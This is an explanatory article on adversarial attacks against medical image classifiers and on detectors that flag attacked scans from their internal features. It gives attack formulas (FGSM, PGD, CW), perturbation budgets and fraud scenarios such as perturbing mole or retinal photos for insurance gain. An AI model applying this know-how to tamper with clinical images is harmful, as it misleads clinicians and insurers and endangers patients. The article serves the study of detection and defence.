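# Detecting adversarial attacks on medical image classifiers from their internal features

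## Medical image classifiers, adversarial examples and features

A medical image classifier is a program that takes a scan or photograph of a patient's body and returns a diagnosis, usually with a probability. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, which perform a long series of calculations on the image. Developers tune the networks' millions of parameters on images with known diagnoses. In April 2018, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the first such program that may diagnose without a clinician's input (Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, 2018). It detects diabetic retinopathy, which is damage to the retina caused by diabetes.

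An attacker can change the diagnosis these networks give by shifting an image's pixel values very slightly, in a calculated pattern, while the image looks the same to a doctor. The altered image is called an adversarial example. Many proposed defences leave the classifier unchanged and add a detector, a second program that inspects the numbers the classifier computes on the way to its answer and flags images for which those numbers are abnormal. The detector's reliability depends on what these numbers are and how an attacker can change them.

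### From pixels to a diagnosis

Finlayson and colleagues built a typical medical image classifier. They took ResNet-50, a 50-layer network already trained on ImageNet (a large collection of everyday photographs), and trained it further on a public set of retinal images to detect "referable" retinopathy, meaning grade 2 or worse.

A classifier receives a photograph as a grid of numbers. A common input size for a ResNet is 224 by 224 pixels, and each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, which makes 150,528 numbers in total. The first layers combine neighbouring pixels into new numbers that are higher where there is, say, an edge or a dark spot. Later layers combine those into numbers that track larger patterns, and by the end the grid has shrunk to a list of 2,048 values for the whole photograph. All these intermediate numbers are called features. Nobody assigns them a meaning, and they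 develop during training because they help reduce errors. Treating a layer's features as coordinates gives each image a position in that layer's feature space.

The final list of 2,048 values is the penultimate layer, since only the class scores come after it. For each class k, the network multiplies every penultimate feature zₙ by a fixed weight wₙₖ, adds up the results and adds a constant bₖ. Yao, He and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Medical Image with Hierarchical Feature Hiding*, write this class score, or logit, as

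lₖ = Σₙ wₙₖ · zₙ + bₖ

A second formula, the softmax, turns the scores into probabilities: pₖ = exp(lₖ) / Σⱼ exp(lⱼ). With two classes, the probabilities depend only on the gap between the scores. If the photograph scores 3.2 for "referable" and 1.2 for "not referable", the gap of 2 gives an 88% probability of referable disease. Swapping the two scores would lower that probability to 12%, and a patient who needed a specialist would be sent home without a referral.

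The weights and constants are fixed after training, so an attacker's changes to the pixels can affect the diagnosis only by changing the penultimate features. Every successful attack therefore changes these features, which makes them a natural place to put a detector.

### The perturbation budget

According to Dong, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Survey on Adversarial Attack and Defense for Medical Image Analysis*, an adversarial example is an altered image that the model gets wrong and that lies within a distance ε of the original. The usual measure of distance is the L∞ norm, which is the largest change to any pixel. Ma, Niu and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Based Medical Image Analysis Systems*, attribute its use to its consistency with human perception. The perturbation budget ε therefore limits the change to each pixel separately, and an attacker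 may change every pixel by the full amount.

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. If an attack may change each value by at most 1/256 of that range, it can in practice move it by only one step, for example from 117 to 116 or 118. Nobody sees that change on a screen. The review *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging* cites results for cancer classifiers attacked with almost exactly this budget (ε = 0.004), where accuracy fell to 25.6% on CT scans, 23.9% on mammograms and 6.4% on MRI.

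Changing each pixel by one step can greatly change a classifier's output. Dong and colleagues cite an explanation by the computer scientist Ian Goodfellow and others that networks behave in a nearly linear way, and in a linear system small changes add up. In a simplified example, a class score is a weighted sum of the 150,528 pixel values, on a scale from 0 to 1, and all weights have the same size w, some positive and some negative. Moving each pixel by 1/256 in whichever direction raises the score increases it by 588w. Moving each pixel by the same amount in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 1.5w, because the changes mostly cancel. Real networks are not linear, but the comparison shows why an attack can affect the score much more than camera noise of the same strength.

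### Four standard attacks

Four attack methods recur in studies of medical images. Each uses the gradient, which lists how fast some quantity changes as each pixel changes. For the first three methods, that quantity is the classifier's loss, normally minus the logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class. Raising the loss therefore pushes the classifier towards error. In the retinal example above, the loss is about 0.13 when the correct class has a probability of 88% and about 2.1 when it has 12%.

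The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) does this in one step. It moves every pixel by the full budget in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ loss)

The basic iterative method (BIM) maximises the same loss in many smaller steps. After each step, it brings any pixel that has exceeded the budget back within it and recomputes the gradient, because the best direction changes as the image changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure, but it starts from a random point within the budget. Ma and colleagues note that researchers normally regard it as the strongest attack of this gradient-following kind. The Carlini and Wagner attack (CW) replaces the loss with the correct class's score minus the highest score among the other classes. It lowers this difference until a wrong class leads by a margin that the attacker has chosen. The version common in medical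 work uses the same stepwise procedure as PGD.

An attacker can also choose a specific wrong answer and lower the loss for it, instead of raising the loss for the correct answer. Yao and colleagues work with these targeted attacks, and Ma and colleagues with untargeted ones. The two kinds are equivalent when there are only two classes, because there is only one wrong answer to choose.

Finlayson and colleagues reduced their retinal classifier's accuracy from 91.0% to zero using 20 steps of PGD with ε = 0.02 (about 5 of 256 intensity levels, if pixel values run from 0 to 1). The classifier's average confidence rose from 90.4% on clean photographs to 100% on attacked ones, so checking for low confidence would not have detected the attack. Their classifiers for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays and for melanoma on skin photographs also fell to zero accuracy.

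All four attacks optimise only the classifier's output. They do not control where the features end up, which accounts for most of the success of feature-based detectors.

### Who would tamper with a scan

*Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, 2019), a policy article in *Science*, discusses motives for attacking medical classifiers, chiefly insurance money. Finlayson and colleagues describe medical fraud as already a $250 billion industry, and some American doctors routinely bill for more expensive services than the ones they performed. If an insurer pays to remove a mole only when a melanoma classifier confirms the need, a dishonest practice might first submit photographs of other people's moles. Once the insurer checks that the pictures belong to the right patient, the practice could perturb the genuine photograph instead. Finlayson and colleagues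 show that this can work on a real image. A network that rated a mole benign with over 99% confidence rated the perturbed picture malignant with 100% confidence.

Others could also profit from adversarial attacks. The *Science* article describes a company that adds noise to the images taken after treatment in a drug trial, so that an algorithm measures an improvement. In their 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues describe an insurer as the attacker. If it must pay for eye surgery whenever a classifier confirms retinopathy, it could perturb the mildly positive photographs to pay for fewer operations. Attackers could also have sabotage as their aim. Ma and colleagues mention an attacker who wants misdiagnoses to cause disruption, and Yao and colleagues mention a software vendor trying to discredit a rival.

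Fraud is a more plausible threat than outside sabotage. A practice that submits its own images already has legitimate access to them. It can also choose borderline cases, on which specialists disagree, so that a human reviewer does not find the classifier's output suspicious. An outside saboteur has to break into the hospital's systems first. That may not be very hard, since *Adversarial Attack Vulnerability of Medical Image Analysis Systems* (2020) cites a finding that imaging systems have the most security issues of all connected medical devices. But an intruder with that access could also use cruder attacks. Healthcare in Europe's *Radiology vs. ransomware* (2026) covers new cybersecurity guidelines for defending imaging departments against ordinary cyberattacks such as ransomware.

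In 2019 Finlayson and colleagues wrote that adversarial attacks had yet to be found in health care, and as of October 2026 no confirmed attack on a clinical imaging system appears to be public. The one contrary claim is AI Security Wire's *Incident Report* (2026), which describes six weeks of perturbed chest X-rays at an NHS trust in the east of England. The report is anonymous, names neither the trust nor the software vendor, and seems to have no second source, so it cannot count as a documented attack. Researchers have, however, established that medical image classifiers are vulnerable to such attacks, which Dietrich, Gong and Patlas (2025) reaffirm in *Adversarial artificial intelligence in radiology*.

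AI-generated medical images are a related threat that has had more attention in the press. The Straits Times' *Fake X-rays created by AI fool radiologists* describes a study in which only 41% of radiologists who did not know the study's purpose spontaneously identified the AI-generated X-rays among real ones. Detecting entirely synthetic images like these is a different problem from detecting a faint perturbation in a real scan, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

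### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the classifier's parameters and can compute exact gradients. A semi-white-box attacker knows the architecture but not the parameters, so they train another network of the same design, attack it, and submit the resulting images to the real classifier in the hope that they transfer. A black-box attacker knows even less and has to use some other substitute model or estimate gradients from the classifier's outputs.

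Papers label attack settings differently. Finlayson and colleagues call their second experiment "black box", but the substitute model had the same architecture as the victim model, which makes the attack semi-white-box in the terms used here. Accuracy fell to 0.01% on retinal photographs, 15.1% on chest X-rays and 37.9% on skin photographs, so keeping the parameters secret gave the skin classifier some protection and the retinal classifier none. Finlayson and colleagues argue that architectures are hard to keep secret in medicine because nearly all the successful published systems start from one of a few ImageNet networks and because reviewers and regulators expect openness.

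None of these labels covers what the attacker knows about the detector. An attacker can know every parameter of the classifier without knowing that a detector exists, as in standard PGD. A claim that a detector withstands "white-box attacks" may therefore mean only that it catches attackers who don't know about it. An attacker who does know the detector can build an adaptive attack, which searches for a perturbation that both fools the classifier and passes the detector. Between these cases, an attacker who only suspects that something is checking the features can try to keep them near normal values without knowing how the check works.

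### Preventing an error and detecting tampering

Some defences are designed to make the classifier label attacked images correctly. The best known is adversarial training, which adds attacked images with correct labels to the training set. Others clean the image before classification. This is risky in medicine because, as Dong and colleagues point out, the part of a scan that decides the diagnosis may occupy only a few pixels, and cleaning can remove it.

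A detector only sorts inputs into legitimate and adversarial, without offering a diagnosis. Ma and colleagues explain the interest in detection by noting that newer attacks had wholly or partly evaded other defenses.

There seems to be no standard procedure for handling a flagged scan. The obvious course is to withhold the automatic diagnosis and have a doctor read the image. This usually works because a perturbation too faint to see leaves the visible anatomy intact, so the doctor reads the tampered scan much as they would have read the original. The exceptions are borderline cases, which a careful fraudster would choose.

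Checking whether someone has altered an image file requires a record of the original. In *Science*, Finlayson and colleagues suggest that hospitals store a hash of each image when it is captured. A hash is a short code computed from a file, and practically any change to the file produces a different code. Investigators could therefore compare the stored hash with the hash of the image the classifier received. The method needs secure storage that many hospitals would have to build, and harmless steps such as compression also change the hash. It also misses interference before capture. In the 2018 paper, Finlayson and colleagues imagine an ophthalmologist who sticks a specially computed patch on the camera lens. Where hashes are available, they reveal an altered file without any analysis of features, so detectors are most useful where hashes are missing, for instance at an insurer that receives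 images from thousands of practices.

### Two measures of a detector

A detector usually gives each image a suspicion score, and someone then has to choose the threshold above which an image counts as adversarial. Take ten clean images and two different attacks, each tried on five images, with these invented scores:

| Images | Suspicion scores |
|---|---|
| Clean | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 9, 14 |
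| Attack A | 7.5, 12, 15, 16, 20 |
| Attack B | 10, 11, 12, 13, 15 |

The AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen attacked image has a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. For attack A there are 5 × 10 = 50 pairs of one attacked and one clean image. The attacked image with a score of 7.5 outscores seven clean images, the one with 12 outscores nine, and the other three outscore all ten. That makes 46 pairs out of 50, an AUC of 92%. Guessing would give 50%. An AUC well below 50% means the detector usually gives attacked images lower scores than clean ones.

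TPR@90 is the true positive rate at the threshold that lets 90% of clean images pass. Here a threshold of 9 passes nine of the ten clean images. Four of the five images from attack A score above 9, so TPR@90 is 80%. Attack B has the same AUC, again 46 pairs out of 50, but all five of its images score above 9, so its TPR@90 is 100%. AUC averages over every possible threshold, whereas a clinic has to use one. At the TPR@90 threshold, one in ten clean scans triggers a false alarm.

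## Why ordinary attacks produce unusual features

An attack must change the penultimate features to change the diagnosis, but the new values need not be abnormal. Healthy and diseased retinas, for example, produce different features, and both sets of values are ordinary. Standard attacks produce abnormal values partly because of how they use the gradient, and partly because the features of medical classifiers are very easy to change. The gradient's role follows from simple algebra, but the evidence that medical features change more easily than others comes from experiments, which are harder to interpret.

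### A fixed direction

Yao and colleagues prove that in a classifier with two classes, the gradient on the penultimate features points in the same direction throughout an attack. Call the classes 0 and 1, and suppose an attacker wants to change the diagnosis from 0 to 1. The attack then lowers the loss −log p₁, where p₁ is the probability of class 1. Differentiating this loss through the softmax gives p₀ for the score of class 0 and p₁ − 1 for the score of class 1. Feature zᵢ enters the two scores with the weights wᵢ₀ and wᵢ₁, so the chain rule gives

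∂loss/∂zᵢ = p₀wᵢ₀ + (p₁ − 1)wᵢ₁ = (1 − p₁)(wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁)

because p₀ = 1 − p₁. The weights stay the same during the attack, and only p₁ changes. The factor 1 − p₁ is always positive and is the same for every feature, so it alters the size of the gradient but never its direction.

Suppose features A and B have weight differences wᵢ₀ − wᵢ₁ of −2 and 1. At the start of the attack, when p₁ is 0.1, the gradient is 0.9 × (−2, 1) = (−1.8, 0.9). When p₁ reaches 0.99, the gradient is 0.01 × (−2, 1) = (−0.02, 0.01). The gradient is now 90 times smaller, but lowering the loss still means raising A and lowering B, with A moving twice as far as B.

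However, the attacker can only edit pixels, and the layers between the pixels and the features determine which feature changes are possible. The features therefore may not follow the gradient exactly. In Yao and colleagues' experiments, they followed it fairly well. Features with a larger difference wᵢ₁ − wᵢ₀ rose more, and different attacks moved the features in similar directions.

### Pushing on after the diagnosis has flipped

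FGSM, BIM and PGD use only the sign of the gradient, so their steps stay the same size even when the gradient shrinks 90-fold. An attack whose steps were proportional to the gradient would nearly stop. Suppose that brightening one pixel raises feature A at a rate of 0.3 and feature B at a rate of 0.2. The gradient for that pixel is −1.8 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.36 at the start, when the classifier is 90% sure of the right answer, and −0.004 when it is 99% sure of the wrong one (p₁ = 0.99). Both numbers are negative, so the attack brightens the pixel by one full step in both cases.

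These attacks also keep running after they succeed. Yao and colleagues use steps of 0.02/256 and set the number of steps so that a pixel could cover its budget twice, which takes 100 steps for a budget of 1/256. If the diagnosis changes after 20 steps, the other 80 still work to widen the gap between the two scores.

The CW attack, by contrast, stops raising the classifier's score for the wrong class once that score leads by a set margin. Comparing it with attacks that continue past that point can help determine how much of the abnormality comes from overshooting.

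### More than two classes

With more classes, the result holds for only some of the features. If t is the class the attacker wants, the gradient becomes

∂loss/∂zᵢ = Σₖ pₖ(wᵢₖ − wᵢₜ)

The differences in brackets are still constant, but the probabilities in front of them change separately, so the sum can change sign. For example, a feature might have a weight of 1 for the target class, 2 for class a and 0 for class b. If class a has a probability of 0.8 and class b of 0.1, the gradient is 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7, and the attack lowers the feature. If these probabilities later become 0.1 and 0.3, the gradient is 0.1 − 0.3 = −0.2, and the attack raises the feature.

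If a feature's weight for the target class is at least as high as its weight for every other class, its gradient can never be positive, so the attack always pushes the feature upwards. By the same algebra, the attack always pushes a feature downwards if its weight is lowest for the target class. Yao, He and colleagues (2020) counted the features that always go up in a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small everyday photographs in ten classes. They reported the count in *A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks*, an earlier version of the same work. For one target class, there were 159 such features out of 2,048, or about 8%, slightly below the 10% expected if the highest weight were equally likely to belong to any class.

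They then compared how the features had changed after two steps and after ten, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was 0.83 for the 159 features and 0.675 for all 2,048, so the restricted theorem does identify the features that move most consistently. Both values probably overstate the support for the theorem, because the comparison appears to measure both changes from the clean image, in which case the change after ten steps already includes the change after two.

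### When a push produces an outlier

Normal images of class 1 lie in the fixed gradient direction from images of class 0, which is how the classifier tells the two classes apart. A fixed gradient direction therefore does not by itself make the final features abnormal.

As an example with invented values, suppose an image of class 0 has A = 0.4 and B = 3.0. Leaving out the constants, class 1 scores 2.2 points below class 0, so p₁ is 0.1. Suppose also that normal images of class 1 have values around A = 3 and B = 2, and that the attack can move the features exactly along the fixed direction. When the features reach A = 3.1 and B = 1.6, p₁ is 0.99 and the image looks like a normal member of class 1. If the attack moves them the same distance again, they reach A = 5.8 and B = 0.3, far from any normal image. The theorem holds at both points, but whether a detector can find the attack depends on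 how far the features move and how widely normal features vary.

Yao and colleagues therefore added a measurement in the 2020 version of the work. They divided each penultimate feature by its highest value on any clean image, then recorded the largest result for each image, so no clean image could exceed 1. The attacked images had much higher maxima than the clean ones, so some of their features were far outside the clean range, and the excess grew with the perturbation budget. Above a budget of 4/256, the extreme values kept growing under BIM but stopped growing under CW, as one would expect if BIM overshoots and CW stops at its margin.

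Overshooting can't be the whole explanation, though. In these experiments, the CW margin was the average lead of the highest score over the next one on each dataset, so CW didn't need to go far beyond ordinary confidence, yet detectors catch it about as well as BIM. The likely reason is that many different sets of features give the same score. In the example, A = 2.3 and B = 0 also gives a p₁ of 0.99, although no normal image has these values. A real disease changes many features together, in proportions that appear in the training data, but an attack that optimises only the scores doesn't have to reproduce these proportions.

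### How far medical features can move

The theorem also applies to classifiers of everyday photographs, because it needs only a softmax on top of a weighted sum. Yet detectors tend to do worse on everyday photographs than on medical images. To look for the reason, Yao and colleagues used what they call a stress test. They replaced BIM's loss with the average value of the features in one layer, so that the attack raised or lowered that average as far as it could, regardless of the diagnosis. They ran this attack on a ResNet-50 for fundus images (photographs of the retina) and on another for CIFAR-10, with ε = 1/256.

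| Average feature | Fundus, clean | Fundus, lowered | Fundus, raised | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, lowered | CIFAR-10, raised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 36 | 0.048 | 0.032 | 0.084 | 0.037 | 0.031 | 0.043 |
| Layer 45 | 0.191 | 0.084 | 0.731 | 0.166 | 0.136 | 0.203 |
| Layer 48 | 0.375 | 0.098 | 2.048 | 0.190 | 0.148 | 0.264 |

At layer 48, the attack could raise the average by 1.673 on fundus images and by 0.074 on CIFAR-10, a difference of about 23 times. These figures somewhat exaggerate the contrast because the clean fundus average was already twice as high, but the relative increases, 446% and 39%, still differ by a factor of 11. The gap widens with depth, as the increases at layer 36 were 77% and 18%. Features in these layers cannot fall below zero, so abnormal values have much more room at the top of the range than at the bottom.

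*A Hierarchical Feature Constraint to Camouflage Medical Adversarial Attacks* (Yao, He and colleagues, 2021), the conference version, reports the same numbers with a budget of 8/256. The correct budget is probably 1/256, because both the 2020 version and the 2023 article give that figure for the stress test.

Image size is a bigger problem. CIFAR-10 images are 32 by 32 pixels, while the fundus images were 299 by 299 in the 2020 experiments and 256 by 256 in the later ones. Even the smaller fundus images have 64 times as many pixels as CIFAR-10 images. A larger image gives the attacker more small changes to add up, so the stress test could be measuring this advantage rather than anything about medical images.

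An experiment with three-dimensional scans in the 2023 article makes the concern more serious. Yao and colleagues trained a network to identify the cause of a brain haemorrhage from CT volumes of 30 × 270 × 270 points, roughly 11 times as many values as in their flat colour images. They attacked it using BIM with tiny budgets, between 0.01/256 and 0.2/256, and the attack succeeded more often on the volumes than on the flat images, especially at 0.02/256. This comparison is weak because a ResNet-18 classified the volumes by four causes, while a ResNet-50 classified the flat images by two diagnoses. But when they halved the resolution of the volumes along each axis, leaving an eighth of the values, the classifier became significantly harder to attack.

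The downsampling test is better evidence because the diagnostic task stays the same. It still has a flaw, as a coarser scan also loses fine detail, and the classifier may have relied on exactly the detail that was easiest to disturb. Yao and colleagues themselves claim only that the result "somewhat confirms" the idea that more input values make a network more vulnerable. If they are right, image size must also explain part of the contrast between fundus images and CIFAR-10. (Budgets this small are a way of probing the network and would make poor attacks in practice. CT scanners commonly store 4,096 levels of brightness, and a change of 0.02/256 is about a third of one level, so rounding would usually erase it.)

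In their 2023 article, Yao and colleagues partly addressed the objection about size by repeating the stress test with chest X-rays and ImageNet. At a ResNet's usual input size, ImageNet photographs are nearly as large as the medical images. The medical features again changed more drastically, so size doesn't seem to account for the whole difference.

It remains unclear why the features of fundus images are so easy to move. An ImageNet classifier learns to separate a thousand classes using more than a million photographs, while the fundus classifier learned to separate two classes using about 2,900. A network that has learned an easy distinction from few examples might have fragile features whatever the pictures show. One could test this by training the same network on a few thousand photographs of cats and dogs at the same resolution. If their features were as easy to move as those of fundus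 images, the cause would be the small two-class task rather than the medical content of the images.

### Why medical classifiers give way so easily

Ma and colleagues measured how large a perturbation an attacker needs. They trained ResNet-50 classifiers on fundus images, chest X-rays and skin photographs, each with two classes, and ran white-box attacks on them. These are the accuracies at ε = 1/255:

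| Attack | Fundus | Chest X-ray | Skin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.0% | 94.0% | 87.6% |
| FGSM | 1.2% | 1.9% | 30.0% |
| BIM | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| PGD | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.4% |
| CW | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.2% |

With a budget of 1/255, all three stepwise attacks brought accuracy below 1% everywhere. At 0.3/255, accuracy on the chest X-rays was already down to 1.6% under BIM, 0.6% under PGD and 0.5% under CW. The full budget is therefore more than three times what an attack needs for nearly all of these images, and BIM and PGD use the surplus to push the features further. The attacks are thus visible in the features for the same reason that the classifier is vulnerable to them.

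Ma and colleagues also trained chest X-ray classifiers with three and four classes and found them even easier to attack. Under BIM at 0.3/255, accuracy was 0.7% with three classes and 0.2% with four. They conclude that datasets with more classes are more vulnerable. However, their attacks were untargeted, so any wrong answer counted as a success, and more classes mean more possible wrong answers. The four-class model was also less accurate to begin with (84% on clean images). These two facts alone are reason to expect some increase in attack success.

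Ma and colleagues' main comparison has the same problem. They call medical images much easier to attack than natural ones, which often require a budget above 8/255, but that figure is for targeted attacks. Making a classifier assign a photograph to one particular class out of a thousand is harder than making a two-class classifier give the other answer. An untargeted attack never needs a larger budget than a targeted one, because any successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one. The eightfold difference therefore probably overstates how much more fragile medical classifiers are.

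Yao and colleagues give a closer comparison, with targeted attacks on both datasets. Success falls below 95% on chest X-rays only when the budget is smaller than 0.5/256, but on CIFAR-10 it does so when the budget is smaller than 8/256. CIFAR-10 still has ten classes to the X-rays' two, and its images are again much smaller. Medical classifiers do seem more fragile, but neither comparison reliably shows how much more.

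Ma and colleagues attribute the fragility mainly to using networks designed for ImageNet, which they consider too large for the fairly simple distinctions that medical classifiers have to make. In a middle layer, they found that the features were simple patterns for medical images and complex shapes for everyday photographs. They also mapped the loss around individual images by moving each image up to 8/255 in two directions, one from the classifier's own gradient and the other from separately trained models. The loss rose very steeply around medical images and stayed rather flat around everyday photographs. Citing earlier work, they attribute such steep surfaces to using an overly complex network on a simple problem.

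Saying that the loss is steep comes close to restating the vulnerability, since an attack is easy when the loss rises quickly under small changes. The explanation that the network's size causes this steepness is plausible but untested, because Ma and colleagues used a ResNet-50 throughout these experiments and did not compare it with smaller networks on the same scans.

Ma and colleagues suggest that the images themselves are a further cause. Gradient maps show that some medical images have much larger sensitive regions than everyday photographs, perhaps because the classifier responds to rich biological textures in areas with no bearing on the diagnosis. Larger sensitive regions give an attacker more pixels worth changing. They concede that this is only part of the explanation, because some natural images also have complex textures.

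One explanation for why the attacks are so visible in the features is that they change which parts of the image the classifier relies on. Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the regions most responsible for a class score, shows this change. In an attacked photograph of a cat, the highlighted region moved from the ear to the face, which is still part of the cat. In attacked medical images, it moved from the lesion to areas irrelevant to the diagnosis. The features of a clean medical image are usually active in only a small part of the scan, so activity elsewhere stands out, whereas an everyday photograph activates a large area even without an attack.

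This fits well with the large values in the stress test. A ResNet averages each of its final feature maps over the whole image before it computes the class scores, so activity that spreads into the background would raise the average. But Ma and colleagues chose the attention maps as illustrations, so the maps do not show how often attention leaves the lesion. The account also does not apply to attacks that make a healthy patient look ill, because a healthy retina has no lesion for the classifier's attention to leave.

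## How detectors score an image's features

Published detectors use very different formulas to score a scan's features, but the procedure around the formula is nearly always the same.

The developer first chooses which layers the detector reads. This is usually the penultimate layer, because every successful attack changes its features, but some detectors read all layers. The classifier then processes the image while the detector records the features. Most layers of a ResNet produce grids of values, and developers often average each grid into one number, as Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) do in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. A formula turns each layer's features into a score. If the detector reads several layers, it combines their scores before applying the threshold.

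Ma and colleagues attacked images that the classifier had not trained on and had classified correctly. They used four fifths of the images to build the detectors and the rest to test them, which gave them up to 8,515 fundus images for building a detector but at most 426 skin photographs. The classifier's penultimate layer has only 128 features because they inserted a small extra layer before the class scores.

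Some detectors model the features of clean images and flag images whose features depart from them. Others learn from examples how the features of attacked images differ from those of clean ones. The results of this second kind may depend on which attacks the developer chose, so it matters at what stage each method uses attacked images.

### Kernel density

Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, assume that attacked images land in parts of the feature space where clean images are rare. Their kernel density score measures how crowded an image's surroundings are:

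KD(x) = (1/|Xₜ|) · Σᵢ exp(−‖φ(x) − φ(xᵢ)‖² / σ²)

Here φ(x) stands for the penultimate features of image x, and t for the predicted class. The sum runs over the set Xₜ of training images in that class. Each training image contributes a number between 0 and 1, which is larger the closer its features are to those of x.

Suppose σ is 1 and there are three training images. A clean scan at distances of 0.5, 1 and 2 from them gets contributions of 0.78, 0.37 and 0.02, so its density is their average, 0.39. An attacked scan at distances of 2, 3 and 3.5 has a density of only 0.006. The formula in Ma and colleagues' paper lacks the minus sign in the exponent, which must be a misprint. Without it, the attacked scan would have a higher density than the clean one, about 72,000 compared with about 20.

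If an attack changes a diagnosis from healthy to diseased, the formula compares the image with diseased training images. Feinman and colleagues followed a few handwritten digits through a BIM attack and found that the density for the original class fell while the density for the new class rose. The two usually crossed near the step where the prediction changed. Attacked images therefore approach the new class, and kernel density detects them only if they stay outside its densest region. Feinman and colleagues acknowledge that the method may fail when an attacked image comes very close to normal members of the new class.

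The bandwidth σ sets how far a training image's influence reaches. If it is too small, the density is a set of isolated spikes, and even a clean scan can fall between them. If it is too large, the spikes merge into one smooth hill that also covers abnormal images. Feinman and colleagues suggest the value that makes the training images most probable, which requires no attacked images. In *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, Ma, Li and colleagues (2018) instead chose the value that detected attacks best, which ranged from 0.26 to 3.79 across three sets of small images. Their method uses attacked images to tune σ, even though the density is computed only from clean ones.

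### Mahalanobis distance

Kernel density treats a given distance the same in every direction, but clean features vary widely in some directions and hardly at all in others. Mahalanobis distance accounts for this variation. For example, if two uncorrelated features have a mean of 0 and variances of 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are both 2 units from the mean in ordinary distance. The squared Mahalanobis distance here divides each squared deviation by that feature's variance and adds the results, which gives 2²/4 = 1 for the first point and 2²/0.25 = 16 for the second. The second point scores higher because a value of 2 is four standard deviations from the mean for the second feature, but only one for the first.

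The general formula also accounts for features that rise and fall together:

D²(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ)

where f(x) is the list of features, μ is their mean over clean images and Σ is the covariance matrix, which holds the variance of each feature and the covariance of each pair. Suppose two features both have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9, perhaps because the same disease raises both. The point (1, 1) then has a squared distance of about 1.05, and the point (1, −1) has one of 20. Neither feature is unusual by itself in either case, but clean images almost never combine a high value of one with a low value of the other. This makes the distance well suited to attacks that raise a class score without keeping the features in their natural proportions.

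Lee and colleagues compute a separate mean μ꜀ for each class c and one covariance matrix that all classes share. Their confidence score is minus the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

M(x) = max꜀ −(f(x) − μ꜀)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ꜀)

The nearest class can differ from the one the classifier predicts. In an early layer, where a small perturbation has had little effect, the nearest class may still be the true one.

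This score assumes that the features of each class follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution. Lee and colleagues justify the assumption by a link to the softmax. Up to a constant, the logarithm of the Gaussian density for class c is

−½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f + μ꜀ᵀΣ⁻¹f − ½ μ꜀ᵀΣ⁻¹μ꜀

The first term is the same for every class, so it cancels when the softmax turns scores into probabilities. The remaining terms are a weighted sum of the features plus a constant, which is how a network computes its class scores. Gaussian features with a shared covariance therefore lead to a softmax classifier.

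A softmax doesn't imply Gaussian features, since other distributions also lead to one, and Lee and colleagues say only that the features "might" be Gaussian. As evidence, they assigned images to the nearest class mean and matched the softmax's accuracy on three sets of everyday images. This supports the means and the covariance, but because accuracy depends on the differences between classes, it is weak evidence about the outer edges of the distribution, where a detector makes its decisions.

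The classifier's own probabilities are a poor detector because the term −½ fᵀΣ⁻¹f, which depends on how extreme the features are overall, cancels out of them. The term therefore has no effect on the diagnosis, so an attack that optimises only the diagnosis doesn't control it.

Using a separate mean for each class may not matter much. *Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* finds that a single mean for all classes detects attacks about as well as Lee and colleagues' separate class means, at least in its 2020 experiments on standard image sets. Yao and colleagues' medical study also gives a formula with one mean per layer.

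Before scoring, Lee and colleagues optionally change the image slightly in the direction that lowers its distance, much like an FGSM attack aimed at making the image look normal. In their tests, this helped separate familiar images from images of a different kind. It requires computing a gradient for every layer the detector reads.

### One Gaussian for all clean scans

Li and Zhu (2020), in *Robust Detection of Adversarial Attacks on Medical Images*, used a simpler model that needs neither attacked images nor diagnoses. They fitted a single Gaussian to the 1,024 features from which DenseNet-121, a 121-layer network trained on chest X-rays with 14 possible findings, computes its class scores. The detector rejects an image if its features have a probability density under this Gaussian below a threshold, which is set so that 95% of the clean training images pass.

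They work with the logarithm of the density, because the density itself is too small for a computer to store. It contains the factor (2π)^(−512), or about 10^(−409), while the smallest numbers in ordinary double-precision arithmetic are around 10^(−308). A Cholesky decomposition, which writes the covariance matrix as a triangular matrix R times its own transpose, makes the calculation manageable:

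log p(y) = −½ [2 Σᵢ log Rᵢᵢ + ‖R⁻¹(y − μ)‖² + d log 2π]

Here y is the list of features and d is their number. The middle term is the squared Mahalanobis distance, and the other two are the same for every image. Li and Zhu's model therefore ranks images exactly as a Mahalanobis distance with one mean would. (Their paper omits the logarithm in front of Rᵢᵢ. This shifts all scores equally, so it makes no difference as long as the threshold shifts too.)

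Calculating the distance requires the inverse of the covariance matrix, which doesn't exist if some combination of features never varies among the clean images. Li and Zhu add a small constant λ to each feature's variance. Others use a pseudo-inverse, which ignores the directions without variation. *Igeood* (2022) describes this as often necessary for Lee and colleagues' method. If an attack moves the features one unit in such a direction, the squared distance increases by 100 with λ = 0.01 but doesn't change with the pseudo-inverse, even though clean images never vary in that direction.

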